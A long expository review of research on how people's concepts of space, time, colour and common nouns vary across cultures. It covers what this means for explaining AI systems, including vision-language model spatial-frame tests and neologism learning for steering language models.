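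Researchers who build a concept bottleneck model, a network that predicts from named concepts alone, usually need people to label pictures for every concept. If two annotators use "in front of" as English speakers do and a third uses it as Hausa speakers do, they will disagree about many pictures. If the project settles disagreements by majority vote, as projects often do, the English answer will win every time and the third annotator will look careless.

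In these models, the choice of concepts limits what the network can do as well as what people can say about it. For example, if a robot's bottleneck has only the concepts "left cup" and "right cup", and none for the robot's heading, the network could never learn to pick the western cup.

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that tends to appear with something specific, such as any mention of snow. Large networks have too many features for people to name by hand, so researchers often use a language model to name them. They show it passages or pictures that strongly activate a feature and ask for a short description. Then they ask a language model to predict, from the description alone, how active the feature will be on other examples, and compare the predictions with the real activity.

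This checks fidelity and can catch bad descriptions. But if most of the test pictures were taken facing north, "a cup on the left" will score well for a feature that responds to cups in the west, just as "on its right" did for the robot. The language model can propose a better description only if its candidates include compass directions.

Researchers also test explanations on people, measuring whether participants find them clear, trust them or can use them to predict what the system will do. The participants' concepts therefore influence which methods become widely used.

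### Who takes part in user studies

*Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 of these user studies, published between January 2012 and July 2022. Of these, 99 did not report their participants' country or region. Of the 107 that did, 87 sampled only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries, and 53 of them included participants from the United States.

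Of the 206 studies, 87 (42%) reported sampling only Western populations. The abstract's claim that most studies did so is true only of those that reported a location. The studies that didn't report one may well have had similar samples, since 60 of the 206 recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks whose workers mostly live in the US.

Peters and Carman also checked whether each study drew "unrestricted" conclusions, which go beyond the population it sampled, as in "users prefer X".

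| Participants | Studies | Studies with an unrestricted conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only WEIRD | 87 | 63 (72%) |
| Mixed | 11 | 7 (64%) |
| Only non-WEIRD | 9 | 5 (56%) |

Broad conclusions were common regardless of who took part, and the lower rows contain too few studies for the differences to mean much. The criterion is also strict, because a single sentence puts a study in the last column. One of the suggested corrections changes "non-experts can analyze our explanations" to "non-expert participants could analyze our explanations". Many researchers would probably accept this change without feeling they had conceded anything, so the percentages partly measure how researchers write.

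In the same review, 193 of the 206 studies did not mention that culture might affect how people respond to an explanation, a result I find hard to explain away.

Of 34 literature reviews of the field, 28 did not mention that people's needs might vary with culture, and 32 did not comment on the Western samples. The search covered only papers in English, so it may have missed relevant work in Chinese and other languages.

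### Minds or circumstances

Peters and Carman doubt that people everywhere want the same kind of explanation, mainly because of psychological studies of how people explain each other's behaviour. For example, someone might explain why a nurse helped a patient by saying that she wanted to help, or that looking after patients is a nurse's job. Peters and Carman call the first type of explanation internalist, because it cites something inside the person, and the second externalist. In the studies they cite, participants in the US leaned towards internalist explanations, while participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cited social norms, the difficulty of a task or economic circumstances.

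They list other differences that could affect explanations of AI:

- Korean participants wanted more information about context than American ones did when they explained behaviour.
- Malaysian participants preferred detailed explanations of indeterminate situations, while American participants preferred simple ones.
- East Asian participants tended to group objects by similarity and Western participants by rules, which might make examples more helpful to some readers and rules more helpful to others.
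- Some cultures have no close equivalent of the English concepts "think", "belief" or "desire", and in some Pacific societies people are reluctant to speculate in public about what others are thinking.

Yet 183 of the 206 user studies focused on explanations that cite a system's internal workings, often in mental terms. Only seven considered explanations that cite factors such as social rules, context or social function. One teaching system justified its choice of exercise with "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" Peters and Carman suggest an externalist alternative, that the exercise suited most other users at the same level.

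No study in the review compared how people react to the two styles, so the claim that the usual style suits Western readers better is still a prediction. There are reasons to be cautious about it. The psychological studies are about how people explain other people, and someone who explains a nurse by her role may be happy to hear about the weights inside a machine. Peters and Carman's "internalist" category also covers both "Wiski thinks" and a plain list of importance scores, though such a list is not much like a belief. Some of their suggested pairs differ in more than style. For example, one original explanation states how confident the system is, but the externalist version does not, so a fair experiment would need to give both groups the same information.

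If the prediction is right, the scheme that dominates this research is shared by most of the people who take part in it, but not by most people in the world. Peters and Carman cite estimates that WEIRD countries have 12% of the world's population and that collectivist cultures, where they expect externalist explanations to be more popular, have 70%. They warn against treating either group as uniform. The flight task supports this warning, since Latin Americans at universities responded very differently from rural Spanish speakers.

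### Which frame models use for a picture

Researchers can at least report where the participants in a user study live, but when a language model writes an explanation, they have to infer the model's conceptual scheme from its answers. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* introduced COMFORT, a test that uses computer-generated pictures to do this for spatial frames of reference.

In the simpler scenes, one ball circles another in steps of 10 degrees, giving 36 pictures. The model receives a picture and answers a question such as whether the red ball is to the left of the blue ball. A ball has no front, so these scenes show how the model assigns one. In the other scenes, a basketball circles something that has a front, such as a sofa, a horse or a laptop, and a person stands nearby, facing sideways. "Left of the sofa" can then refer to the camera's left, the person's left or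 the sofa's own left.

Counting correct answers would be misleading, because models tend to say yes too often and because "left" is a matter of degree. So the researchers took the probability that the model gave to "yes" rather than "no", and rescaled it so that the model's lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. They compared the result with an ideal curve:

ideal value = (cos θ + 1) / 2

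Here θ is the angle between the ball's actual position and the direction named in the question. If the question is about "left", the ideal value is 1 for a ball exactly to the left, 0.5 for a ball directly in front or behind, and 0 for a ball exactly to the right. The error is the root mean square difference between the model's values and the ideal ones, multiplied by 100.

A model that matched the curve perfectly would have an error of 0, and one that matched it with left and right swapped would have an error of 71. Random answers gave about 46. A model that was always right but never expressed doubt would have an error of about 24, because the curve includes some doubt near the boundary. Each frame has its own curve, so the frame with the lowest error best describes the model's answers.

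Six of the nine models tested clearly preferred the usual English convention for the balls, in which the near side is the front, and left and right are the viewer's. The other three, all from the BLIP family, had no clear preference. When the scene contained an object with a front and the question named no viewpoint, the same six models preferred the camera's viewpoint. GPT-4o's average error was 35 for the camera's viewpoint and 51 for each of the other two viewpoints.

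GPT-4o preferred the camera's viewpoint much more clearly for left and right than for front and back. For "behind", the camera's viewpoint and the object's own fitted its answers about equally well (errors of 38 and 37, respectively). The Tsimane' showed the reverse pattern, though on a very different task. They were more egocentric about near and far than about left and right.

The models did badly when the question told them to take another viewpoint. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time when told to use the camera's viewpoint, but it averaged about 51% for the person's and the object's viewpoints, where guessing would give about 50%. Some models got worse even when the question named the viewpoint they already used by default, with LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy falling by 15 percentage points. The extra phrase itself seems to have caused these drops.

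### English conventions in Tamil and Hausa

The researchers then translated the questions and tested GPT-4o in 109 languages, with the ball at only four positions around each object. The relative frame fitted its answers best in nearly all the languages. The exceptions included Konkani, Kurdish and Amharic, where its answers were close to random.

As with trees, languages differ in which side of a ball counts as its front. They even differ in which side counts as its left. The table shows three conventions and GPT-4o's error for each.

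| Convention | Ball on the near side | Ball on the viewer's left | English | Tamil | Hausa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual in English | in front | left | **35.8** | **40.4** | **41.0** |
| Listed for Tamil | in front | right | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| Listed for Hausa | behind | left | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 |

GPT-4o followed the English convention in all three languages, probably because developers of multilingual models rely heavily on training captions machine-translated from English. A caption translated into Hausa keeps the English speaker's idea of where the front is.

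Even the English convention describes GPT-4o's Tamil and Hausa answers only moderately well, since its errors of 40 and 41 are not far below the 46 for random answers in the ball scenes. The questions were machine translated, although the researchers checked them by translating them back. The conventions listed for Tamil and Hausa come from earlier literature, not from speakers who looked at these pictures. Hausa speakers can also use the English convention, though they favour it less, and Tamil speakers differ in which frame they habitually use.

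*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) shows how to get a better baseline. The study collected 6,400 responses from 320 native speakers of English and Chinese about the words for "this" and "that". The English speakers reliably distinguished near things from far ones but had trouble taking another person's perspective. The Chinese speakers switched perspectives easily but tolerated more ambiguity about distant things. With similar data for Hausa, researchers could compare a model with what people do, including how much they vary.

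It is also debatable whether a model should change its convention with the language. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) describes a conflict between cultural awareness and language neutrality, which means representing a concept the same way in every language. Neutrality makes sense for "dog", because a picture of a dog shows a dog whatever language the viewer speaks, but it is much harder to defend for "in front of", which English and Hausa speakers use differently.

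COMFORT left out the absolute frame on the grounds that it introduces little ambiguity, which is true of a question that already contains the word "north". But every question used "left", "right", "in front of" or "behind", so a model could not answer in compass terms, and the pictures did not show where north was. The test therefore shows how a model interprets "left", but not whether it would use "left" rather than "west". The questions could not be translated properly into a language like Guugu Yimithirr, which has no spatial words for left and right.

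### What newer models can do

All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and later models are much better at using a frame when a task requires it. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) tested this with text alone. Models read lists of grid coordinates and had to describe paths or say where things were. In some tasks "right" always meant the same direction on the grid, while in others it depended on which way a traveller was facing.

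| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give directions along a path, with fixed axes | 89 | 100 |
| Give directions along a path, with axes that turn with the traveller | 67 | 100 |
| Say where a target is from the traveller | 96 | 100 |
| Say where a target is from another object, as the traveller sees it | 65.5 | 93 |

The first two rows give the percentage of paths that the model described entirely correctly. The last two rows give a score out of 100 for how much its spatial terms overlapped with the correct ones. Sidhu and Hockenmaier call the last task "allocentric", but in the terms used here it needs the relative frame, because the answer depends on the traveller's view.

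With pictures, GPT-4o fell back on the viewer's frame, but its mistakes on these grids came from falling back on the fixed one. It would work out that the traveller had turned, then carry on as if "right" still meant the original direction. So a model may not have a single default frame, any more than the Tsimane' or the Hai||om do. The frame it uses by default seems to depend on whether it gets a picture or a list of coordinates.

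In the last task, many models said that a target was "behind" an object when it was between the traveller and the object. Sidhu and Hockenmaier count this as an error, which it is in English, but it would be correct by the Hausa convention. This shows how a scoring rule can build in one group's convention without anyone noticing, though it doesn't mean that the models learned this usage from Hausa.

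Models have also become better at compass directions. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, Cohn and Blackwell (2025) gave 28 models 5,760 questions, such as which way the lake lies from someone walking south along its east shore (west). The best score was 92%, by OpenAI's o1, up from 60% in their earlier tests. Guessing would score 12.5%. But some scores changed when the person was cycling or driving instead of walking, which should make no difference. Even o1 was right only 55% of the time on questions about someone walking beside a road, though Cohn and Blackwell say those questions could be worded better.

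A high score on this test doesn't require much understanding of space. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a one-billion-parameter model on about 78% of the questions raised its score from 4% to 100%. When the model was trained only on one type of question about lakes, it got every question about islands wrong. It had learned that the water is on the opposite side from the named shore, which is true of lakes but not islands. A model can therefore write fluent explanations in compass terms by matching word patterns, and those explanations may fail when the situation changes.

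Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, tested 13 models in eight languages on written descriptions of household scenes. The models did far worse on questions that required a change of viewpoint than on questions about simple facts. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 89% of the simple facts right but only 26% of the viewpoint questions. Native speakers who tried a sample of the viewpoint questions without taking notes scored 0% in all eight languages. Skipped questions counted as wrong, so the human scores may partly reflect people giving up. Either way, the test gives no reason to think models are worse than people at changing viewpoint from text alone.

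This test includes the absolute frame, but none of its seven main findings compares the frames. Pan and colleagues also assign a typical frame to each language, and some of these assignments look doubtful. For example, they list Japanese as intrinsic, but the Japanese players in the photograph game used the relative frame to tell the toy man's positions apart.

Some newer models still benefit from help with viewpoints. *AlloSpatial* (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro a spatial tool and prompts for using it, without further training. On one set of spatial tasks, their scores rose by 7, 18 and 6 points respectively. Most of the improvement was on tasks that involve relative direction, route planning or a rotated viewpoint.

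### What models say when nobody names a frame

Most of these tests tell the model which frame to use, so they measure ability rather than preference. An explanation is usually more like an answer to an open question. Chen and colleagues asked five models questions such as where the plant is, without naming a viewpoint, and checked whether the answers named one. Qwen 2.5-VL omitted the viewpoint 95% of the time, and the other four, including GPT-4o, did so at least 99% of the time.

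This is not necessarily a fault, since English speakers rarely add "from where I'm standing" either, but it becomes a problem when the reader has a different frame in mind. Chen and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot that had to find "the plant right of the sofa", where the correct plant was the one on the sofa's own right. When the sofa faced the robot, the standard version of Qwen 2.5-VL failed in all ten trials. It succeeded in all ten when the reference object was a wheelchair facing away from the robot, because the wheelchair's right was then also the robot's right.

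After Chen and colleagues trained the model on their own examples, it succeeded in all ten trials with the sofa but only five of ten with the wheelchair. They attribute the wheelchair failures to viewing angles that hid which way the wheelchair was facing.

But the sofa result depends on what counts as correct. According to COMFORT, English speakers who say "right" without specifying a viewpoint usually mean the viewer's right, so the original model may have understood the instruction as most English speakers would. The same behaviour counts as following the English convention in one test and as a failure in the other. Chen and colleagues also excluded compass directions, so neither test can show whether a model would choose them by itself.

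No one seems to have published a repeat of COMFORT's language comparison on a newer model, so the evidence that models carry English conventions into other languages comes mainly from GPT-4o. The strongest models at the end of 2026 may behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results make it likely that these models could follow the Hausa convention if someone explained it to them, but the results don't show that Gemini would follow it when a Hausa speaker simply asks a question.

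### When a model writes the explanation

A language model might tell a technician who reads Hausa that a warehouse robot stops when a person is in front of the barrier. If the model behaves as GPT-4o did in COMFORT, the sentence will be in good Hausa but will follow the English convention for "in front of". The technician will expect the robot to stop for people on the far side of the barrier, when it actually stops for people on the near side. An explanation can therefore be in the reader's language without using the reader's concepts, and a translator who checked the words would find no error.

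Using a second model to check the explanation may not help. If both models use the English convention, the second will interpret the sentence according to that convention and predict the robot's behaviour correctly. The explanation will get a high fidelity score, even though the technician would predict the opposite. The score shows that the explanation works for a reader who shares the writer's convention, so researchers need to test the explanation with the people who will use it.

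The same applies when a model names the internal features of a network. A model that usually describes pictures from the camera's viewpoint will tend to label a feature "a cup on the left", and a second model with the same tendency is unlikely to reject that label.

Newer models can probably handle simple scenes well enough that the main obstacle is now that users have to realise compass terms might fit better before they can ask for them. A model can also avoid some disputed terms. Chen and colleagues trained theirs to replace "in front of" with phrases such as "between the observer and the woman", which English and Hausa speakers would interpret the same way.

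## Do people's concepts differ in the same way outside space?

Most explanations of AI systems use non-spatial words like "spam", "tumour" or "aggressive", and it isn't obvious that people differ over these as they do over "left" and "east". Time is a good first case because so many languages describe it with spatial words.

### An uphill future

Tzeltal speakers use "uphill" and "downhill" to describe time as well as the location of objects such as cups. April is uphill of March, and a meal made ahead of time is prepared "downhill". If people think about time in the frame they use for space, Tzeltal speakers should arrange a sequence of events with later ones further uphill.

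In *Time and Space in Tzeltal*, Brown (2012) tested this with 12 adults in Tenejapa. They laid eight sets of four photographs on the ground, each set in order. One set showed an egg, a hatching chick, a baby chick and a grown chicken. After four sets they made a half turn, so that Brown could tell relative layouts from absolute ones. In a second task, Brown put down a blank card to represent a time and asked where other times would go. For example, if the card was "today", she asked where "yesterday" and "tomorrow" would go.

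Five participants ordered the photographs consistently, but each used a different direction: left to right, right to left, away from the body, east to west, and along the uphill–downhill line. (Brown's tables are inconsistent about which end of that line was the future.) In the second task, nobody mainly used the uphill–downhill line. Brown then counted only the 114 responses that followed a coherent strategy with some basis in how Tzeltal speakers talk. Of these, 77 were relative and 37 absolute, the opposite of what Brown had predicted. Because the count leaves out more than half of all responses, it is better evidence against a shared uphill habit than for a relative one.

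*No Metaphorical Timeline in Gesture and Cognition Among Yucatec Mayas* (Le Guen and Pool Balam, 2012) found even less of a link in another Mayan language. Yucatec Maya speakers point accurately to real places, including distant ones behind them. But they point at the ground by their feet to mean "now" and above their heads to mean any remote time, past or future. When 26 adults ordered the photographs, the most common layout was left to right (32% of responses), followed by a pile with the earliest picture at the bottom (26%). Only two people's layouts could have been geocentric, and those may have been due to chance. The second task baffled everyone. People replied that the question made no sense, or that tomorrow was in the same place as today.

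Le Guen and Pool Balam suggest that the geocentric habit hinders people from mapping time onto space. If every direction around a speaker already indicates real places, a backward point for "the past" would seem to indicate whatever is behind the speaker. This may be right for Yucatec Maya, but it doesn't hold generally. Brown has seen Tenejapans point over their shoulders for the past. She also cites a study of speakers of Kuuk Thaayorre, an Aboriginal language of Australia, who lay out the photographs from east to west but don't use compass terms when they talk about time. So Kuuk Thaayorre speakers use their geocentric frame for time in layouts but not in speech, Tenejapans use theirs in speech but hardly in layouts, and Yucatec Maya speakers use theirs in neither. Knowing that a reader locates objects by compass direction is therefore not enough to know how to draw that reader a timeline.

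### Where languages agree about colour

Colour is among the best-measured domains outside space. In the World Color Survey, fieldworkers showed 330 colour chips, one at a time, to about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages and asked them to name each chip's colour. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten neutral shades from black to white.

In *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, Kay and Regier (2003) used these data to test whether colour terms in different languages are more alike than expected by chance. They reduced each term to a single point, the average of the chips people gave that name. They then measured the distance from each term to the nearest term in every other language and added up these distances. A small total means that the terms cluster.

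To find out what total to expect by chance, they rotated each language's terms together round the colour circle by a random amount. Terms centred on red, yellow and blue, for example, might move to orange, green and purple, with much the same spacing. They did this 1,000 times, and the rotated terms were always more scattered than the real ones. The real terms also tend to centre on colours that have basic names in English. On average, 153 individual speakers' centres fell on each of the 11 chips that best match the English terms, compared with 61 on each of the other chips.

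This is strong evidence of shared structure in the centres of categories, but languages differ in where they put the boundaries. Most languages in the survey have a single term for green and blue, and almost none have terms for pink or orange. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* describes Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, in which one term covers most of green and blue and another covers parts of what English speakers call green, yellow and orange. Kay and Regier cite experiments in which Berinmo and English speakers were each better at distinguishing colours from memory when a boundary in their own language ran between the colours.

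Speakers of most of the surveyed languages can therefore use one colour word to describe a classifier that accepts anything green or blue, but they might need a comparison, such as "the colour of leaves", for one that accepts only green. English is in the minority here and takes two words for the first classifier and one for the second.

Colour naming also varies a lot within languages. *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity* sorts 2,367 of the survey's speakers by how each used colour words. They fall into three to six naming systems, which recur in unrelated languages, and most languages have speakers of more than one system. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports an extreme case among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. They left many colours unnamed and agreed little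 on names for most of the rest. The familiar categories appeared only when the researchers analysed the whole community's answers together, so a description of "the Hadza colour scheme" might fit few individual Hadza.

Speakers of the same language also differ in their colour vocabulary. In the first round of *The color communication game*, 31 English speakers used 94 colour terms between them, but the average player used about 21. According to *NICE*, a paper on a computer model of colour naming, speakers of different languages sometimes choose more similar best examples of a colour than speakers of the same language do. Differences in the lens and light-sensitive cells in people's eyes may be part of the reason.

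### How well do translations match?

Researchers can't show people a physical sample of "beautiful", so *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, by Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), compares the contexts in which people use words. The study covers 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, mainly using text from Wikipedia. A program represents each word by the words that tend to appear around it, so words used in similar contexts get a high similarity score.

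To compare "beautiful" with its French translation, "beau", Thompson and colleagues listed the 100 words closest to "beautiful" in English, then checked whether their French translations were equally close to "beau". "Colourful" has a similarity of 0.55 to "beautiful", but its translation, "multicolore", has a similarity of only 0.22 to "beau". The alignment score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities. They calculated it in both directions and took the average.

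A perfect score would be 1, but when Thompson and colleagues compared two collections of English text, the average was 0.53. Number words, family terms like "daughter" and words like "week" scored between 0.49 and 0.84 across languages, while "dog" scored 0.37 and "feather" 0.12. Thompson and colleagues think the top-scoring words align well because they belong to tightly organised systems. "Five" and "ten" are related in the same way in any language that counts in tens, and a few distinctions, such as sex and generation, organise most words for close relatives. Prepositions were among the worst-aligned words, which fits the trouble with "in front of".

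Languages whose speakers share more cultural traits, such as how they farm or marry, had better-aligned words, even after Thompson and colleagues controlled for geographic distance and shared linguistic history. Some of the misalignment must be noise, but noise can't explain this pattern. However, the alignment scores measure how people write about things, which is only part of what a word means, so a low score for "feather" doesn't show that speakers of two languages would disagree about which objects are feathers. The scores correlate at just 0.33 with human ratings of how well 201 pairs of Dutch and English words translate each other.

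Thompson and colleagues also found that words for concrete things aligned no better than abstract words. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete words do align better. They compared each of about 10,000 words with every other, while Thompson and colleagues compared each word only with its near neighbours. The wider comparison showed that languages organise words similarly within a topic, such as food or the body, but differ more in how they relate one topic to another.

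Lewis and colleagues studied English essays by 38,500 people who spoke other first languages. Essays by people who shared a first language resembled each other more than they resembled the rest, although the effect was weaker among the better writers. So two people who read the same explanation in English may still bring different associations to it.

### One word, many penguins

Even people who share a language and a country can understand common nouns differently. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the US questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Each person answered 36 such questions about one animal or one American politician, then answered them all again.

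When asked the same question twice, people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the word. It is unclear what these figures measure, because 33% can't be a simple rate of agreement. When a question has only two possible answers, random pairs of people must agree about half the time or more, however opinion is divided.

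The main analysis doesn't depend on that figure. It uses a statistical model to group people with similar patterns of answers, adding a group only when this predicts the answers much better. The model accounts for how often people contradict themselves. With 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

A larger sample would probably contain more groups. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In its basic form, for a large sample, it is:

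estimated total = groups found + (groups with one member)² / (2 × groups with two members)

Many groups with a single member suggest that the sample missed others. If a sample contained ten groups, of which four had one member and two had two, the estimate would be 10 + 16/4 = 14. Marti and colleagues used a refined version of this method and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the number of groups was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

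It is debatable whether these are different concepts of a seal or a penguin. Someone who compares a penguin with a whale may be thinking of swimming, while someone who compares it with a chicken may be thinking that both are birds. Both people would call the same animals penguins. The question "which is more similar?" doesn't specify in what respect, much as "make it the same" didn't specify a frame of reference in the experiments with toy animals. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgements depend on which respect people consider. Still, the high consistency of the judgements suggests that people have stable habits about which respects matter, and an explanation that a model "treats penguins like whales" will mean different things to people with different habits.

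People are also bad at noticing these differences. For every answer, participants guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. The guesses stayed at about two-thirds unless actual agreement was above about 80%, when they rose. Even when almost nobody shared their answer, most participants thought they were in the majority. So someone writing an explanation is unlikely to realise, just by thinking about it, that many readers understand a word differently.

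### Why space is easier to translate

| Domain | Exact conversion? | Where do people differ? | Independent check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | Yes, given the viewer's heading | Between groups on some tasks, within them on others | Compass and tape measure |
| Time | Yes for dates, given the full date | Mostly between individuals in the two Maya studies | Clock and calendar |
| Colour | Only with the shade itself | Both between and within languages | Instruments for the light, but not for where "green" ends |
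| Common nouns | None known | Both, but the studies use different measures | For whether a bird is a penguin, but not for what it most resembles |

Dates can have a missing fact, much like the missing heading. Le Guen and Pool Balam report that almost everyone they asked knew their own birthday and their children's, but usually not the year. A birthday without a year can be placed in a yearly cycle, but not on a line from 1950 to 2012.

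A single heading is enough to convert a spatial description of everything a viewer saw from one position. But if someone whose language has one word for green and blue uses it to describe ten doors, an English speaker can't work out which doors are green from any single fact about that person, and has to look at every door. For "graceful", even looking doesn't help, because two people can look at the same seal and still disagree.

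It is also harder to say who is right. Two people can use a compass to settle whether a cup is east of a plate. A biologist, judging by ancestry, could say that a penguin is closer to a chicken than to a whale, but the person who chose the whale may have been thinking of swimming. Sometimes an authority has to choose. Marti and colleagues mention that the US Supreme Court once ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words. The ruling settled the tax but didn't show that botanists were wrong to call a tomato a fruit.

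Colour naming and the Maya layouts show that members of one group can differ too much for a single translation to suit them all. One translation for each group might be enough where people differ mainly between languages or cultures, as Peters and Carman suggest they do in the style of explanation they prefer. For nouns, nobody can yet say whether people differ more between groups or within them, because Thompson and colleagues compared texts in different languages, while Marti and colleagues compared the judgements of people in one country.

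Fidelity also depends on the reader here, as it did for the technician who reads Hausa. If an image classifier is explained as "it accepts graceful animals", one reader might correctly predict 90 of 100 decisions using their idea of "graceful", and another only 60. By contrast, "it puts the cup on the east side" has the same fidelity for every reader who can find east.

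## Should people learn the model's concepts instead?

An explanation can teach its readers a new concept, as a biology teacher does with "mammal". If a model relies on a concept that no reader has, teaching that concept might work better than any translation into familiar ones.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should learn machine concepts. They draw human and machine concepts as two partly overlapping circles, and they expect even the concepts that seem shared to differ on closer inspection. They therefore propose neologisms (new words) for human concepts that people want to teach to machines and for machine concepts that people want to learn.

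Hewitt and colleagues' main example of a machine concept comes from the board game Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo surprised expert players with move 37 and went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern that people had not thought of. That is plausible, but a single move can't show it, because a program can also find a surprising move by calculating further ahead than people can.

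They also hope that new words will make researchers less quick to assume that a network uses human concepts. Researchers at OpenAI found a unit whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Calling it "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that it may differ from what they mean by sentiment. This is useful, but a neutral label only helps people avoid a wrong interpretation. Researchers could not have learned from such a label that Othello-GPT distinguishes "mine" from "yours".

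The gap between human and machine concepts may close without new words, since larger models have become steadily better at using human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap seemed to narrow only while machines were catching up with people, and that it will widen as machines overtake them. They also cite prompts where changing one meaningless word drastically changes the response, for reasons nobody can follow. These prompts are fair evidence that some differences remain, but superhuman ability doesn't by itself imply unfamiliar concepts. For example, a pocket calculator uses arithmetic that people invented, yet it multiplies better than anyone.

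### Training a new word

A language model converts each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding before doing anything else with it. Hewitt and colleagues create a new word in three steps:

1. They add an entry to the model's vocabulary and give it an embedding, which starts out random or as a copy of an existing word's.
2. They put the new word into ordinary requests, and pair each request with a "chosen" response that shows the concept and a "rejected" one that doesn't.
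3. They adjust the embedding until the chosen responses become more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Every other number in the model stays fixed.

Because the rest of the model is frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the new word.

A follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, uses a training objective that Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, also adopt. Let the gain of a response be the logarithm of its probability under the trained embedding, minus the same logarithm under the original model. Training then minimises:

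loss = −log σ(β × [gain of chosen − gain of rejected]) − log σ(β × gain of chosen)

Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that Park and colleagues set to 0.2. The part with the square brackets rewards the embedding for favouring the chosen response over the rejected one. On its own, it would allow both responses to become less likely, as long as the rejected one fell faster. The last part prevents this by rewarding an increase in the chosen response's probability.

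The position paper demonstrates the method on Gemma, a language model from Google. A new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". None of Gemma's responses to the test requests met the length limits without the new word, but many did with it.

Another word stood for diversity. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to find a secret number from 1 to 9 by guessing repeatedly. Random guessing succeeds 69% of the time within 10 guesses and over 99% within 40. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it found the number only about 20% of the time, even with 100 guesses. With the new word, its guesses varied much more and it succeeded much more often.

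Hewitt and colleagues meant the remaining word to describe responses that Gemma itself would score highly. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each request, and the training pairs contrasted its highest-scoring response with its lowest. When the researchers asked for "extremely good" responses, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for "extremely not good" responses, again with the new word, the average was 3.2. This compares the new word with its negation, so it doesn't show whether the ordinary word "good" would have worked as well.

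Only this last demonstration conveys a concept from the machine to people. By reading the responses, people learned that Gemma gives high scores to effusive answers and low scores to refusals, and they reported this in ordinary English. The embedding is a list of numbers that nobody can read, so a new word gives people a way to refer to a concept, but they still have to work out what it means. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this.

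### Are the old words enough?

People could instead describe a machine concept in existing words, at whatever length it takes. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may always be possible, but argue that long descriptions stifle communication. Someone who had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one would struggle, and could never form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for short words, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. It implies that the problem with existing words is the length of the descriptions, as with the robot rule that needs four clauses in a relative frame.

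The follow-up paper lets us compare new words with descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on new words for seven kinds of answer, then gave it a twelve-question questionnaire about what each word meant. A stronger model condensed Gemma's replies into a description. To test the description, the researchers put it into the request in place of the new word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. In the table, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% is behaviour that matches the training examples.

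| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words did better on average, but only because of one row, the answers full of "like". Without that row, the descriptions average 92% and the new words 90%.

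Other studies also find that ordinary language does well. Park and colleagues trained one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and a plain English instruction closed 94.8%. For children's answers, the plain instruction won by 85.7% to 69.2%. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a new word for "hallucinations", meaning fluent but false answers, from definitions alone. Telling a model not to produce them cut its false answers from 28.7% to 21.9% with the new word and to 19.1% with the ordinary one. (Correct answers fell too, because the model declined more questions.)

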